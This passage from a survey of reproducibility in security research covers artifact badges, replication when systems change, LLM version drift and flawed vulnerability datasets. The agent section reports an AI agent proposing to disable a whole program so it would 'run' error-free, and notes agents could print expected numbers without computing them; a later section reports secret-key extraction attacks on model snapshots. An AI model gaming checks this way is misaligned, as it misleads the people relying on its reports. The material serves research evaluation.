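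A tolerance can also hide large differences in error rates. If a detector's published accuracy is 99%, a re-run that gets 94.1% is within 5% of that figure, but its error rate is almost six times as high.

### Artifact evaluation

Conferences have tried to fix these problems by recruiting volunteers to test artifacts, usually after accepting the paper. According to Rani and Rossow, the practice began at a software engineering conference in 2011. The first security conferences to adopt it were the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC) and WiSec, a conference on wireless and mobile security, both in 2017. USENIX Security followed in 2020 and CCS in 2023. NDSS began in 2024, with 38 evaluated artifacts according to the *Security Conferences* statistics page, and IEEE S&P joined in 2026.

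Papers that pass receive badges. Many conferences base theirs on the ACM's, which Olszewski and colleagues set out in their survey of replication:

| ACM badge | What the checkers confirm |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifact is in a public archive. |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | It has documentation, fits the paper, includes all the relevant parts and runs. |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | It is also organised well enough for others to adapt. |
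| Results Reproduced | Independent people obtained the main results, at least partly with the authors' artifact. |
| Results Replicated | Independent people obtained the main results without the authors' artifact. |

The details vary between conferences. According to its *Badges* page, IEEE S&P requires permanent storage with a DOI, a lasting identifier like those journals give articles, for the Available badge. That should prevent many broken links, since 95% of the artifacts in the 2023 study were on GitHub, where owners can delete or change them. For the Reproduced badge, IEEE S&P accepts results within an agreed tolerance and allows a scaled-down version of a long experiment if the authors justify it.

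In 2025, USENIX Security began requiring authors to release their artifacts or explain why they could not. Its statistics show that the number of artifacts with badges rose from 142 in 2024 to 394 in 2025. All 394 earned the Available badge, but 190 did not earn the Functional badge. The number with a Reproduced badge rose from 99 to 150. The rule seems to have led many authors to publish their artifacts, but far fewer to have their results checked.

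*ReproDB* (2026), which combines evaluation results from 13 security and systems conferences, identifies open-science policies as the most effective way to get authors to take part in evaluation. But *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 9,000 papers since 2000 and found that sharing grew steadily, with no consistent additional increase after recent policy changes. Both can be right if many of the authors who now go through evaluation would have put their code online anyway. Vansteenhuyse and colleagues did find a clear move to more stable hosting.

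It is harder to establish whether evaluation makes code work better. Rani and Rossow cite the 2023 study as showing that evaluation improves success rates, but *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites the same study as showing no significant improvement in availability or functionality.

The 2023 study tested only whether code was available. It compared the share of papers with code before 2020 with the share from 2020 on and got a p-value of 0.068, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. This was a weak test of evaluation committees, because three of the four conferences had none in those years. At USENIX Security, evaluated artifacts seemed to run more often, but there were too few for a statistical test.

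The 2025 study has better evidence. At ACSAC, artifacts that had been evaluated ran more often than those that had not, by somewhere between 7 and 54 percentage points. At WiSec the range was from 18 points worse to 27 points better, so evaluation may have made no difference there. ACSAC's evaluators spend a month working with authors to fix problems, while WiSec's evaluators try the artifact and report the outcome. That could explain the gap, but authors with tidy code may also be more willing to submit it.

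### What a badge does not show

A badge records what volunteers managed to do on their computers at the time. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tested 97 artifacts that had already earned a top badge at ACSAC or the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium. For about 12%, they could not find the artifact or essential parts of it. Another 23 needed hardware or software that many researchers lack. Of the remaining 62, 43 ran within an hour. Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, an article from the researchers' institute, adds that only 23 took less than ten minutes of active effort and that three had stopped working just four months after evaluation.

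Badges can also be wrong or hard to confirm from outside. When Olszewski and colleagues followed the instructions for 19 artifacts evaluated at USENIX Security in 2022, they agreed with the badges on 15. For some of the other four, the committee could open files that the public could not. In their 2025 study, they found an Available badge on a paper whose repository was empty.

A missing badge is also weak evidence that a paper's results can't be reproduced. The 2025 team reproduced every claim of one paper that had only a Functional badge. Its authors may never have asked for the higher one.

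A paper can deserve its badge and still be wrong, because re-running the code repeats any mistake in it. Evaluators also do not normally look for insecure code.

### Material that authors cannot release

Authors sometimes have good reasons for withholding an artifact. The hospital phishing trial, for example, recorded which employees clicked on which emails, and publishing those records could embarrass people or get them fired. Other data belong to a company or come with a licence that forbids sharing. But in the 2023 study, 243 of the 269 papers that did not make their data available gave no reason.

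When data are private, authors can release their code with invented records in the same format. Outsiders can run the program and see how it calculates each number, but they can't check the published numbers. For two papers at USENIX Security in 2022, only the evaluation committee saw the sensitive data, which gives readers one independent check. Authors can also offer to run an outsider's script on the private data and send back the totals. This allows new analyses, but the outsider has to trust that the authors ran the script honestly.

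Unlike in most sciences, some artifacts in security research can be used as weapons. If a flaw has no patch yet, publishing working attack code puts users in danger. Researchers usually tell the vendor first and wait for a fix, so this danger is often a reason to delay releasing the code rather than withhold it permanently. But the code can stay dangerous after the patch comes out, because many people are slow to install patches.

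A harmless version of an attack is often enough to check the main claim. The program printed in the Spectre paper demonstrates the leak by recovering a secret that it placed in memory, rather than stealing one from another program. Authors can also release code that crashes the vulnerable software without taking control of it, or code that attacks a small target written for the purpose. Outsiders can't use these versions to check how often the full attack succeeds against real systems, so authors should also release the logs of their attempts.

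For user studies, the questionnaire matters as much as the code does elsewhere, because a replicator can't ask the same questions without it. Olszewski and colleagues report that Hamm and colleagues examined 61 user studies published between 2013 and 2018 and found that about half provided the questionnaire and none provided the full responses. Participants' privacy may explain why the responses were missing, but it hardly explains why so many questionnaires were. *How Transparent is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (Klemmer, Schmüser and colleagues, 2025) is a newer study of what such papers disclose, and it includes the raw results of its own analysis so that others can recheck it.

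### Handing the work to an AI agent

Much of the work of re-running old code is trial and error, so researchers have started giving it to AI agents. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the artifacts from the 2023 study. The agent could type commands, read the error messages and try again. Of the 82 artifacts that humans had run just by following the instructions, it got 23 (28%) running.

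The agent also reported success with 46 artifacts that had not at first worked for humans. It may have repaired some of them, but in an early trial the agent proposed disabling an entire program so that it would "run" without errors.

Heye and colleagues also combined the agent with a filter that predicts from the text whether an artifact will run. They report that the combination classified 72% of papers correctly. Always guessing "does not run" would have scored slightly higher, because 74% of the artifacts in that test did not run.

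The agent in these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models would probably do much better. *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (2026) puts typical success rates on benchmarks for reproducing research at 20% to 40%, but those benchmarks also include results from older models. Their tasks also vary widely, from installing and running existing code to writing it from scratch. *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) describes another benchmark, in which agents rate how reproducible a paper is. The best agent's ratings were correct 36.6% of the time.

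An agent's accuracy can depend heavily on the model it uses. When Rani and Rossow had agents sort their 250 security warnings into real concerns and false alarms, one based on GLM-5.2 was right 60% of the time, compared with 94% for one based on Claude Sonnet 5.

Even with a better model, replicators still need to check how the agent got its answer, because an agent that has read the paper could print the expected numbers without computing them. In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, Pradel and colleagues (2026) have a separate judge steer their agent without revealing the correct values, and they reject scripts that copy stored results. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) uses a second agent to inspect the first one's commands, logs and files. A replicator who uses an agent should at least read every change it made to the original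 code.

### Tying published numbers to a real run

A successful re-run shows that the code can produce numbers like the published ones, but not that the authors got theirs that way. They might have run the program twenty times and reported the best result, or made up a plausible table and written the code later. Keita and Homan want conferences to require "nonrepudiable" results, meaning that authors can't later alter or deny what their program produced.

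Their tool, K-Veritas, runs when the author types a short command in front of the usual one. It records the source files, the printed output, and processor and memory use. It then computes a digital fingerprint of the whole record and sends only the fingerprint to an outside service, which signs it with a key that the author never holds. If anyone later changes a single character of the record, the signature no longer matches. The tool also records failed and interrupted runs, so a reader can see how many attempts came before the reported one.

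Keita and Homan admit that a determined cheat could do trial runs without the tool or tamper with the operating system. An honest but badly designed experiment would also get a valid signature. A signature doesn't help anyone install an old version of TensorFlow, which is closer to the problem most replicators face. A signature would be most useful for papers that outsiders cannot re-run because the data are private or the training took months. Private data never leave the author's computer, and readers would have more than the author's word that the run took place.

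## Replicating when the system under study has changed

A replicator can have every file from the original study and still be unable to repeat it because the system it studied has changed. Websites close, vendors patch software, attackers change their habits, and companies update or withdraw AI models.

A patch is the simplest kind of change. Olszewski and colleagues cite work by Tian and colleagues (2018), who found that attackers could abuse a family of modem commands on more than 2,000 Android devices from 11 vendors, and helped the vendors fix the problem. If the attack later fails on an updated phone, the patch probably works, and the original finding still stands. But Hernandez and colleagues found phone firmware in which earlier patches had disappeared, so old vulnerabilities had returned.

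Attackers' behaviour is harder to hold constant. Some researchers use honeypots, which are decoy computers, to observe intruders. Once intruders learn to recognise a honeypot, the same decoy will record different behaviour, even if the first study described its intruders correctly.

In the Tree of Validity, these are all changes of domain. The replicator cannot avoid them, so she needs a way to tell whether a different result comes from the changes or from a mistake in the original study.

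### The cookie study on a newer web

The cookie study by Bollinger and colleagues won a Distinguished Artifact Award at USENIX Security in 2022, so a replicator would have excellent material to work with. The researchers took websites from a popularity ranking dated 5 May 2021 and kept those with a consent management platform, the software behind many cookie banners. They crawled these sites to collect cookies and the declared purpose of each, such as advertising, then used this data to train a classifier that predicts a cookie's purpose.

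When Olszewski and colleagues ran the crawler again in January 2025, 1,032 of the 6,940 web addresses in the artifact (14.9%) no longer resolved. The number of declared advertising cookies was 42% of the original. They attribute the decline to dead websites and changed cookie policies.

Dead websites probably explain the smaller part of the drop. If every site had declared the same number of advertising cookies, losing 15% of the sites would have left 85% of the cookies. On that assumption, the surviving sites declared about half as many as before (0.42 / 0.85 ≈ 0.49). They may have cut back or begun to label their cookies differently. But a crawler written for the cookie banners of 2021 may also miss some newer banners, which would make the drop partly a measurement artefact. To find out, a replicator could compare old and new counts for the 5,908 addresses that still resolved, and visit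 a sample of them by hand to see what the crawler missed.

Everything after the data collection is still reproducible, because anyone can retrain the classifier on the stored data. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledged in their artifact that nobody can collect the cookies of 2021 again. They also described how they expected the collection to change over time, so replicators don't have to treat every lower count as a failure.

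Artifact evaluators sometimes start from stored data even when the system under study has not changed. Yu and colleagues built XCheck, which uses CT scans to detect tampering with 3D-printed medical devices. XCheck earned a Results Reproduced badge, but the evaluators analysed the authors' stored scans and did not print or scan anything themselves. That was sensible given the price of a CT scanner, but it means they could not have noticed a mistake in the scanning.

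### Six studies of code from Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with short pieces of code called snippets. Other users can edit the snippets later. The company releases a copy of the whole site every quarter, so researchers can study the site as it was on a particular date, which they usually can't do with the live web.

Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, found 42 papers about the security of code snippets on Stack Overflow. Only one discussed how later changes to the site might affect its results. Jallow and Bugiel give the example of a snippet posted in January 2013 with three weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues, using data from December 2018, correctly reported that it was insecure and had never been revised. By July 2020, somebody had fixed two of the weaknesses.

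Jallow and Bugiel replicated six studies with newer data. Zhang and colleagues had scanned C and C++ code snippets for weaknesses. Hong and colleagues had built DICOS, a program that uses the edit history of snippets and the discussion around them to look for insecure ones. Rahman and colleagues had searched Python snippets for insecure functions, and Campos and colleagues had checked JavaScript snippets against a list of coding rules. The other two studies, both by Fischer and colleagues, were about the misuse of encryption functions in Java.

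| Original study | What held | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of the weak snippets were weak from their first version | Among weak snippets with one revision, the share that had improved fell from 30.1% to 3.1% |
| Hong and colleagues | DICOS still caught most insecure posts (93% before, 87% now) | The share of its warnings that were correct fell from 91% to 11% |
| Rahman and colleagues | A user's reputation made no significant difference | Questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9% |
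| Campos and colleagues | Almost every snippet broke a rule, usually one about style | Nine snippets broke none, and some rules changed rank |
| Fischer and colleagues, 2017 | Nearly all the insecure snippets stayed insecure | 9 of 2,370 traced snippets became secure |
| Fischer and colleagues, 2019 | Nearly all the labels stayed the same | 8 of 16,343 labels changed in five years |

Jallow and Bugiel conclude that the first four studies gave significantly different results and that the two by Fischer and colleagues were stable. That count is a little misleading in both directions. Campos and colleagues had reported that every snippet had violations, and nine exceptions among hundreds of thousands hardly matter to anyone deciding whether to trust code from the site.

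The two stable results come from a weaker test. Fischer and colleagues had not released their classifier, so nobody could apply it to new snippets. The extended version of *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* instead checks whether later edits to the old snippets changed their labels. This shows that people rarely fix bad encryption code on the site, but not whether newer code is any better.

Jallow and Bugiel got the published numbers when they ran the original code on data from 2018, which suggests that the Python result reflects a real change. If the 2018 and 2022 datasets count snippets differently, though, some of the apparent improvement in Python code may come from that difference. Between the two datasets, the number of answers rose from 44,966 to 72,202 while the number of snippets fell from 529,054 to 239,575, or from about 12 snippets per answer to about 3. The paper doesn't explain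 this drop. The official series of datasets had ended in 2020, so Jallow and Bugiel built the 2022 version themselves with the same open-source tool.

The sharp drop in DICOS's performance is even harder to interpret. Jallow and Bugiel had to repair bugs in the program, and when they ran it on the original data from 2020, it flagged 26,550 posts as insecure instead of the published 12,458. On the 2022 data it flagged 30,359, so nearly 80% of the increase over the published count appeared before the data changed. They attribute the drop in the share of correct warnings to the evolution of the site, but they measured that share only on the new data. The program might have done just as badly on the old posts, or Jallow and Bugiel might have been stricter than the original team in deciding what counts as insecure.

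### Telling a changed world from a faulty original

A replicator can avoid this kind of confusion with four runs:

1. Run the old method on the archived data and compare the result with the paper. This is a reproduction if the original code and data survive.
2. Run the old method on new data.
3. Run the new method on the archived data.
4. Run the new method on the new data.

Many replicators do only the last run and compare its result with the published number. Two things have then changed at once, and statistics cannot separate their effects.

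Jallow and Bugiel did all four for the study by Zhang and colleagues, although they put the full comparison in an appendix. The method here is Cppcheck, a program that scans C and C++ code for weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues hadn't said which version they used, so Jallow and Bugiel tried 15 and settled on version 1.86, which came closest to the published results. They also used the newer version 2.13. Dividing the number of flagged snippets by the number with at least five lines gives these shares:

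| | Data from 2018 | Data from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck 1.86 | 2.3% (16,533 of 724,784) | 2.2% (20,450 of 938,643) |
| Cppcheck 2.13 | 3.4% (24,699 of 724,784) | 3.2% (30,254 of 938,643) |

The share was slightly lower on the newer data with either version of the tool, and the newer tool raised it by about one percentage point on either dataset. Jallow and Bugiel compare the published result, which works out at 1.6%, with the bottom right cell and conclude that the 2022 data contain proportionally more vulnerable snippets. The results in their own appendix suggest that the increase is a measurement artefact. About 0.7 points of it come from rebuilding the method without a language-detection program that was no longer available, and the rest comes from the newer Cppcheck.

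The replicators used the newer tool because they reasoned that Zhang and colleagues would have used it in a later study. That is a fair way to find out what a later study would have reported, but it doesn't show whether the code on Stack Overflow had become less secure.

A difference in method may also explain the finding about revisions. Zhang and colleagues counted 1,218 snippets that had improved through editing, while the replication found only 221. But the 2022 data include the edit history from before 2018, so most of the old improvements should still be there. Unless people deleted those posts or undid the fixes, the method must explain the difference. Jallow and Bugiel did not publish all four runs for this finding.

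The artifact for *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* earned all three badges at USENIX Security in 2025, so independent evaluators reproduced the paper's main results with it. Evaluators check whether an artifact produces the reported numbers, but the problem here is the explanation of those numbers.

In general, a replicator can read the four results like this, where "same" and "different" refer to the published finding:

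| Old method, old data | Old method, new data | New method, old data | New method, new data | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same | same | The finding still holds |
| same | different | same | different | The world has changed |
| same | same | different | different | The methods measure different things, and the original may always have been wrong |
| same | different | same | same | The old method no longer works on current systems |
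| different | any | any | any | The original, the rebuilt method or the archived data contains an error |

In the last row, where DICOS belongs, the replicator should find the error before trying to interpret the other runs. Only the third row can reveal a faulty original, but it doesn't prove that the new method is better. Somebody has to check by hand cases on which the two methods disagree. For Cppcheck, that would mean reading a sample of the snippets that only version 2.13 flags.

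Some real results also don't fit the table, because the world and the method can both change, and then all four numbers may differ. The replicator can still subtract each method's result on the original data from its result on the new data. If the two differences are about the same, they give a reasonable estimate of the change in the world. If they are very different, one of the methods probably handles one of the datasets badly.

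For the cookie study, the first run is possible from the stored data, and Olszewski and colleagues did the second. Nobody seems to have written a newer crawler and tested it against the old one. Running the newer one on the web of 2021 would require saved copies of the sites, and these often aren't enough, because many cookies appear only when scripts run and outside servers respond. A replicator may have to settle for running both crawlers on today's web, which can at least show whether the old one misses cookies now.

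### AI models that change behind one name

Researchers who use a large language model often don't have a copy of it. They send text to a company's servers and get an answer back. The company may keep several dated versions, called snapshots, and the model name a researcher uses may point to different snapshots at different times.

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, examined 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. The most common of the nine kinds of problem they looked for was that readers could not tell exactly which model the study had used. They found this throughout 53 papers (73.6%) and in parts of 9 more, and none of the papers discussed it.

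To see how much it matters, they rebuilt a method by Vishwamitra and colleagues for detecting waves of hateful posts on the social network X. The original paper said that it used "GPT-4". Evertz and colleagues ran the same test with three versions:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision (share of flagged posts that were hateful) | Recall (share of hateful posts flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
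| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% |

One version caught twice as many of the hateful posts as another. The two later versions seem to have set a higher bar for calling a post hateful, and treated some insults as merely toxic. The versions don't all strictly share one name, since GPT-4.1 has its own name and came out after the original study, and Evertz and colleagues list the January 2024 version under GPT-4 Turbo elsewhere in their paper. But a reader who sees only "GPT-4" in an older paper could easily pick the wrong one of the first two.

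A second experiment compared snapshots that do share a name. The researchers gave each model a key, told it to keep the key secret, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and the next in 16.1%. A paper reporting that "GPT-3.5 Turbo" resists such attacks would have been much less accurate a few months later. For the two GPT-4 snapshots the rates were 9.6% and 8.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

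Models that anyone can download have a similar problem because of quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller computer. Evertz and colleagues tested CodeLlama 7b from two popular sources, Ollama and TheBloke. Without quantisation, the attacks succeeded 18% and 19% of the time. With 4 bits per number, they succeeded 15% of the time against Ollama's copy and 58% against TheBloke's. Lower precision does not always make a model more vulnerable to attack. Ollama's copy of Llama 2 7b leaked the key less often at 2 bits (1.6%) than without quantisation (6.1%). Replicators have no standard correction for these differences, so they have to know which file the original team ran.

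Sometimes the old model is no longer available. OpenAI stops accepting requests for a model through its standard interface once the model reaches the "shutdown" stage. A user's post in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* gives 26 March 2026 as the date gpt-4-0125-preview stopped working. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, an unofficial list, gives 23 October 2026 for gpt-4-0613. If both are right, outsiders can no longer repeat the hate-speech experiment that was meant to show why versions matter. The notice can be shorter than the time it takes to publish a paper. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company announced on 2 June 2026 that it would remove some older image models on 1 December, about six months later.

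The four runs can still be partly done if the original team saved every answer the model gave, since those answers can serve as the archived data. A replicator can score them with the original scoring method and with a new one, then do the same with answers from a current model. But she can no longer try a new prompt on the old model.

### Different answers from the same model

Even a fixed snapshot of a language model can give different answers to the same question. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

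Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even when they are set to always pick the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The model's calculations therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is, which the researcher can't see or control. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

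*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports the company's measurements. One large model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs at temperature 0. When the company stopped batch size from affecting the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. This fix makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34% for its own version and 61.5% for the original. A replicator can accept the slowdown on her own computer, but *GYROval* found no hosted service that guaranteed identical answers.

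Short answers from a language model are easier to reproduce than long ones because they contain fewer tokens that could change. *Beyond Reproducibility: Token Probabilities Expose Large Language Model Nondeterminism* (2026) compared several models on four kinds of processor. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 varied negligibly, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. Suppose, for illustration, that at one token in 1,000 the top two candidates are close enough in probability for the choice to change. A one-word verdict would almost never change, but a 500-token answer would change somewhere about 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

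Higher temperatures add much more variation. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), the model Mistral Large had a consistency rate of 97.3% over three runs at temperature 0 and 82.8% at temperature 1.5. On a second task the rate fell from 91.1% to 61.1%.

Temperature 0 does not suit every study. Some reasoning models don't accept the setting, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation. *GYROval* also cites Miller's warning that temperature 0 can bias a result. In security, if an attack works on 10% of attempts at the normal temperature, the model's most likely response is to resist it, so the attack may well fail every time in a test at temperature 0. A real attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts are independent.

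It is better to keep the temperature that the claim is about, repeat every run several times and report the spread. If the old and new results differ no more than repeated runs of the same snapshot do, the difference does not need explaining yet. The spread at temperature 0 will often be much smaller than the effect of a new version. In the hate-speech test, a new version halved the recall.

### What to record

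Most of these problems are easy to prevent while the original study is running but hard or impossible to fix later. Fischer and colleagues left the post numbers out of their 2016 dataset, for example, and Jallow and Bugiel could trace only 59% of its snippets back to the site. Nine of the 42 Stack Overflow papers didn't say which release of the data they had used. The table combines advice from Evertz and colleagues on models, advice from Jallow and Bugiel on software versions, and what replicators would have needed in the cases above.

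| What the study depends on | What to save |
|---|---|
| Live websites | The list of addresses, the date of each visit, the crawler's location and browser version, and the pages and cookies as received |
| A public dataset that keeps growing | The exact release, the query, and the identifier and version of every item |
| Analysis tools | Version numbers, settings and a finished container image |
| Devices or software under attack | The hardware model, the firmware or software version and the installed patches |
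| A hosted AI model | The full snapshot name, how and when the team accessed it, the prompts and settings, and every answer |
| A downloaded AI model | The repository and commit (the identifier of the exact revision), the quantisation level, the program that ran it and the hardware |

For websites, a copy in a public web archive is a useful backup, mainly because its date doesn't depend on the team's own records. The copy may lack the cookies or scripts that the study measured, so the team's raw files matter more.

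Authors can also do part of a future replicator's work. Jallow and Bugiel recommend analysing several dated copies of Stack Overflow as a time series. A study that ran one fixed tool on the copies from 2016, 2018 and 2020 would show whether its finding was stable or changing, and a replicator in 2026 could compare her result with a trend rather than a single point.

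## Finding data and model errors that a re-run would repeat

A re-run can match every number in a paper and still confirm a false conclusion, as it would have with the mirror-image results described earlier. Programs that look for security flaws in code provide some of the clearest cases. Many of these detectors read one function (a short, named piece of a program) and answer "vulnerable" or "safe". Their authors usually report an F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, with recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags:

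F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high.

In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained StarCoder2, a language model for code, on BigVul, a popular dataset of C and C++ functions. It scored 0.68 on BigVul functions left out of training, and anyone who repeats that test should get about the same. They then tested the same trained model on PrimeVul, their own dataset, which has more careful labels and no duplicates. It scored 0.03, which works out to finding about 12 of the 695 vulnerable functions. When trained on PrimeVul instead, the model still scored only 0.18.

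Part of the fall comes from a difference in class balance rather than an error. Vulnerable functions make up about 6% of BigVul but only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set, so the same false-alarm rate lowers the score more on PrimeVul. With its BigVul recall and false-alarm rate, the model would still have scored about 0.57. To explain the rest of the fall, a replicator can check the labels, the train-test split, the dates, possible shortcuts, input length and the prompts.

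### Labels

Checking hundreds of thousands of functions by hand would take too long, so most large datasets label them using a rule. BigVul's creators collected commits (recorded changes to a program) that fix security flaws, and labelled every function that those commits changed as vulnerable. But a fix often changes functions that were not vulnerable. If a programmer repairs a function by making it check the size of a buffer, every function that calls it may have to start passing that size, and the rule would then label those callers as vulnerable too.

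In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three datasets. Only 39 of the functions from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul were actually vulnerable. About half of the wrong labels in BigVul were on functions changed only because of a fix elsewhere. In Devign, more than half came from commits that did not fix a vulnerability.

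An implausibly high score can reveal bad labels. If only 39% of BigVul's "vulnerable" functions are actually vulnerable, a perfect detector would flag only those, and scoring it against the labels would give a precision of 100%, a recall of 39% and an F1 score of 0.56. The best published F1 score on BigVul was 0.96, which a detector can reach only by learning to predict the labels, including the wrong ones. Another sign of bad labels is the same function appearing twice with opposite labels, which Ding and colleagues found in BigVul.

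A replicator can measure how much label errors affect the score by having at least two people relabel a random sample of the test set without seeing the detector's output, then recomputing the score. The labelers need a written rule for judging each case, because careful people disagree. Ding and colleagues judged 24% of Devign's "vulnerable" labels correct in a sample of 50, while Risse and colleagues judged 47% correct in a sample of 100. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, so the two teams probably applied different standards.

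Stricter rules can also improve automatic labels. PrimeVul counts a function as vulnerable if it is the only one that a security fix changed, or if the official description of the flaw points to it. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule were correct, as were 92% of those from the second. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) introduces VulSpot, a newer dataset with a reliability grade for each label, so researchers can measure how much label errors affect a result.

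### Copies in the training and test data

Data leakage means that test material, or information that reveals its answers, reaches a model during training. The simplest kind is a function that appears in both the training and test data. After removing spaces and line breaks, Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in the CVEFixes dataset exactly matched functions in its training data. The figure was 12.7% for BigVul and 3.3% for DiverseVul. DiverseVul had already been de-duplicated, but the method used treated copies with different spacing as different functions.

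Leakage seldom causes an error message. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), a study from outside security, notes that leakage shows up only as patterns in the scores. It can enter before training starts. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, found that researchers often calculate how common each word is across the whole dataset before splitting it, so the training data already reflect the test set.

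Evertz and colleagues measured how much leakage can raise a score. They trained a small code model, CodeT5+, on 60% of the functions in each of three datasets and tested it on another 20%. They then trained more copies, each with a larger share of the test set mixed into the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more.

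A replicator who finds copies should remove them and retrain. She should also keep all the functions from one commit on the same side of the split, since programmers often repair the same mistake in several functions at once. If retraining is impractical, she can score the copied and uncopied test functions separately. A much higher score on the copies suggests memorisation, although the score may also be higher because the copied functions are simpler.

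The problem persists in newer work. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) examines models that detect passwords and keys left in source code, and concludes that their exceptional published results may reflect memorisation.

### Time order

Malware comes in families of similar programs. If researchers split a collection at random into training and test data, some members of nearly every family end up in the training data, and the detector can recognise their relatives in the test data. In real use, it also has to catch families that did not exist when it was trained.

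Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested this with two well-known detectors of Android malware, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They first replicated the original results. Then they ran both detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and changed only how they chose the training and test apps. These are the F1 scores:

| Training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
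|---|---|---|
| Random split across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The error in the third row is easy to make when combining two collections of apps. If the malware is older than the harmless apps, a detector can score well by learning which Android features are new.

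An unrealistically high share of malware can hide all of this. When 90% of the training and test apps were malware, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 even with the apps in the correct time order, but a program that labeled every app as malware would have scored 0.95.

Checking the dates usually reveals the problem, because some training data will be newer than some test data. The fix is to sort all the data by date, train on the older part and test on the newer part, with a realistic share of malware. PrimeVul also splits its vulnerability data by date, using the oldest 80% for training.

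Even if the detector scores lower in this test, the random split still measured how well it separates apps from the same period. That is reasonable to measure, but it isn't what a phone owner cares about. The test may also be harsh, since a company would probably retrain its detector during those two years, but the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

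Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, applied the idea to vulnerabilities. They collected 200 flaws in Linux and the Chromium browser made public from May 2025 onwards, then tested two older detectors and four openly available language models, all released before then. Performance dropped sharply, and most of the models could not reliably find the flaws or tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version, though current models may do better.

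### Shortcuts

Even with correct labels and dates, a detector can succeed by relying on a spurious correlation, in which an irrelevant feature happens to occur with the right answer in the dataset.

Arp and colleagues give an example from Android malware detection. Researchers often take harmless apps from Google Play, while much of their malware comes from Chinese app stores. When Arp and colleagues trained the detector DREBIN on such a mixture, the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. After they replaced the malware with malware from Google Play, DREBIN's recall fell from 96% to 85%, and another detector's fell from 88% to 73%. DREBIN's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless in both tests.

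Another way to find a shortcut is to remove the real evidence and check whether a model still scores well. Risse and colleagues gave a simple model only the number of times each word appeared in a function, not the order of the words. Such a model can't follow what the code does, but it scored 0.86 on BigVul, compared with 0.96 for the best detector. On Devign it scored 0.62 against 0.68. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11 against 0.48, so that dataset may contain fewer shortcuts, or shortcuts that word counts miss.

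This experiment shows that it's possible to score high on BigVul without understanding code. As Risse and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the published detectors do so, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways.

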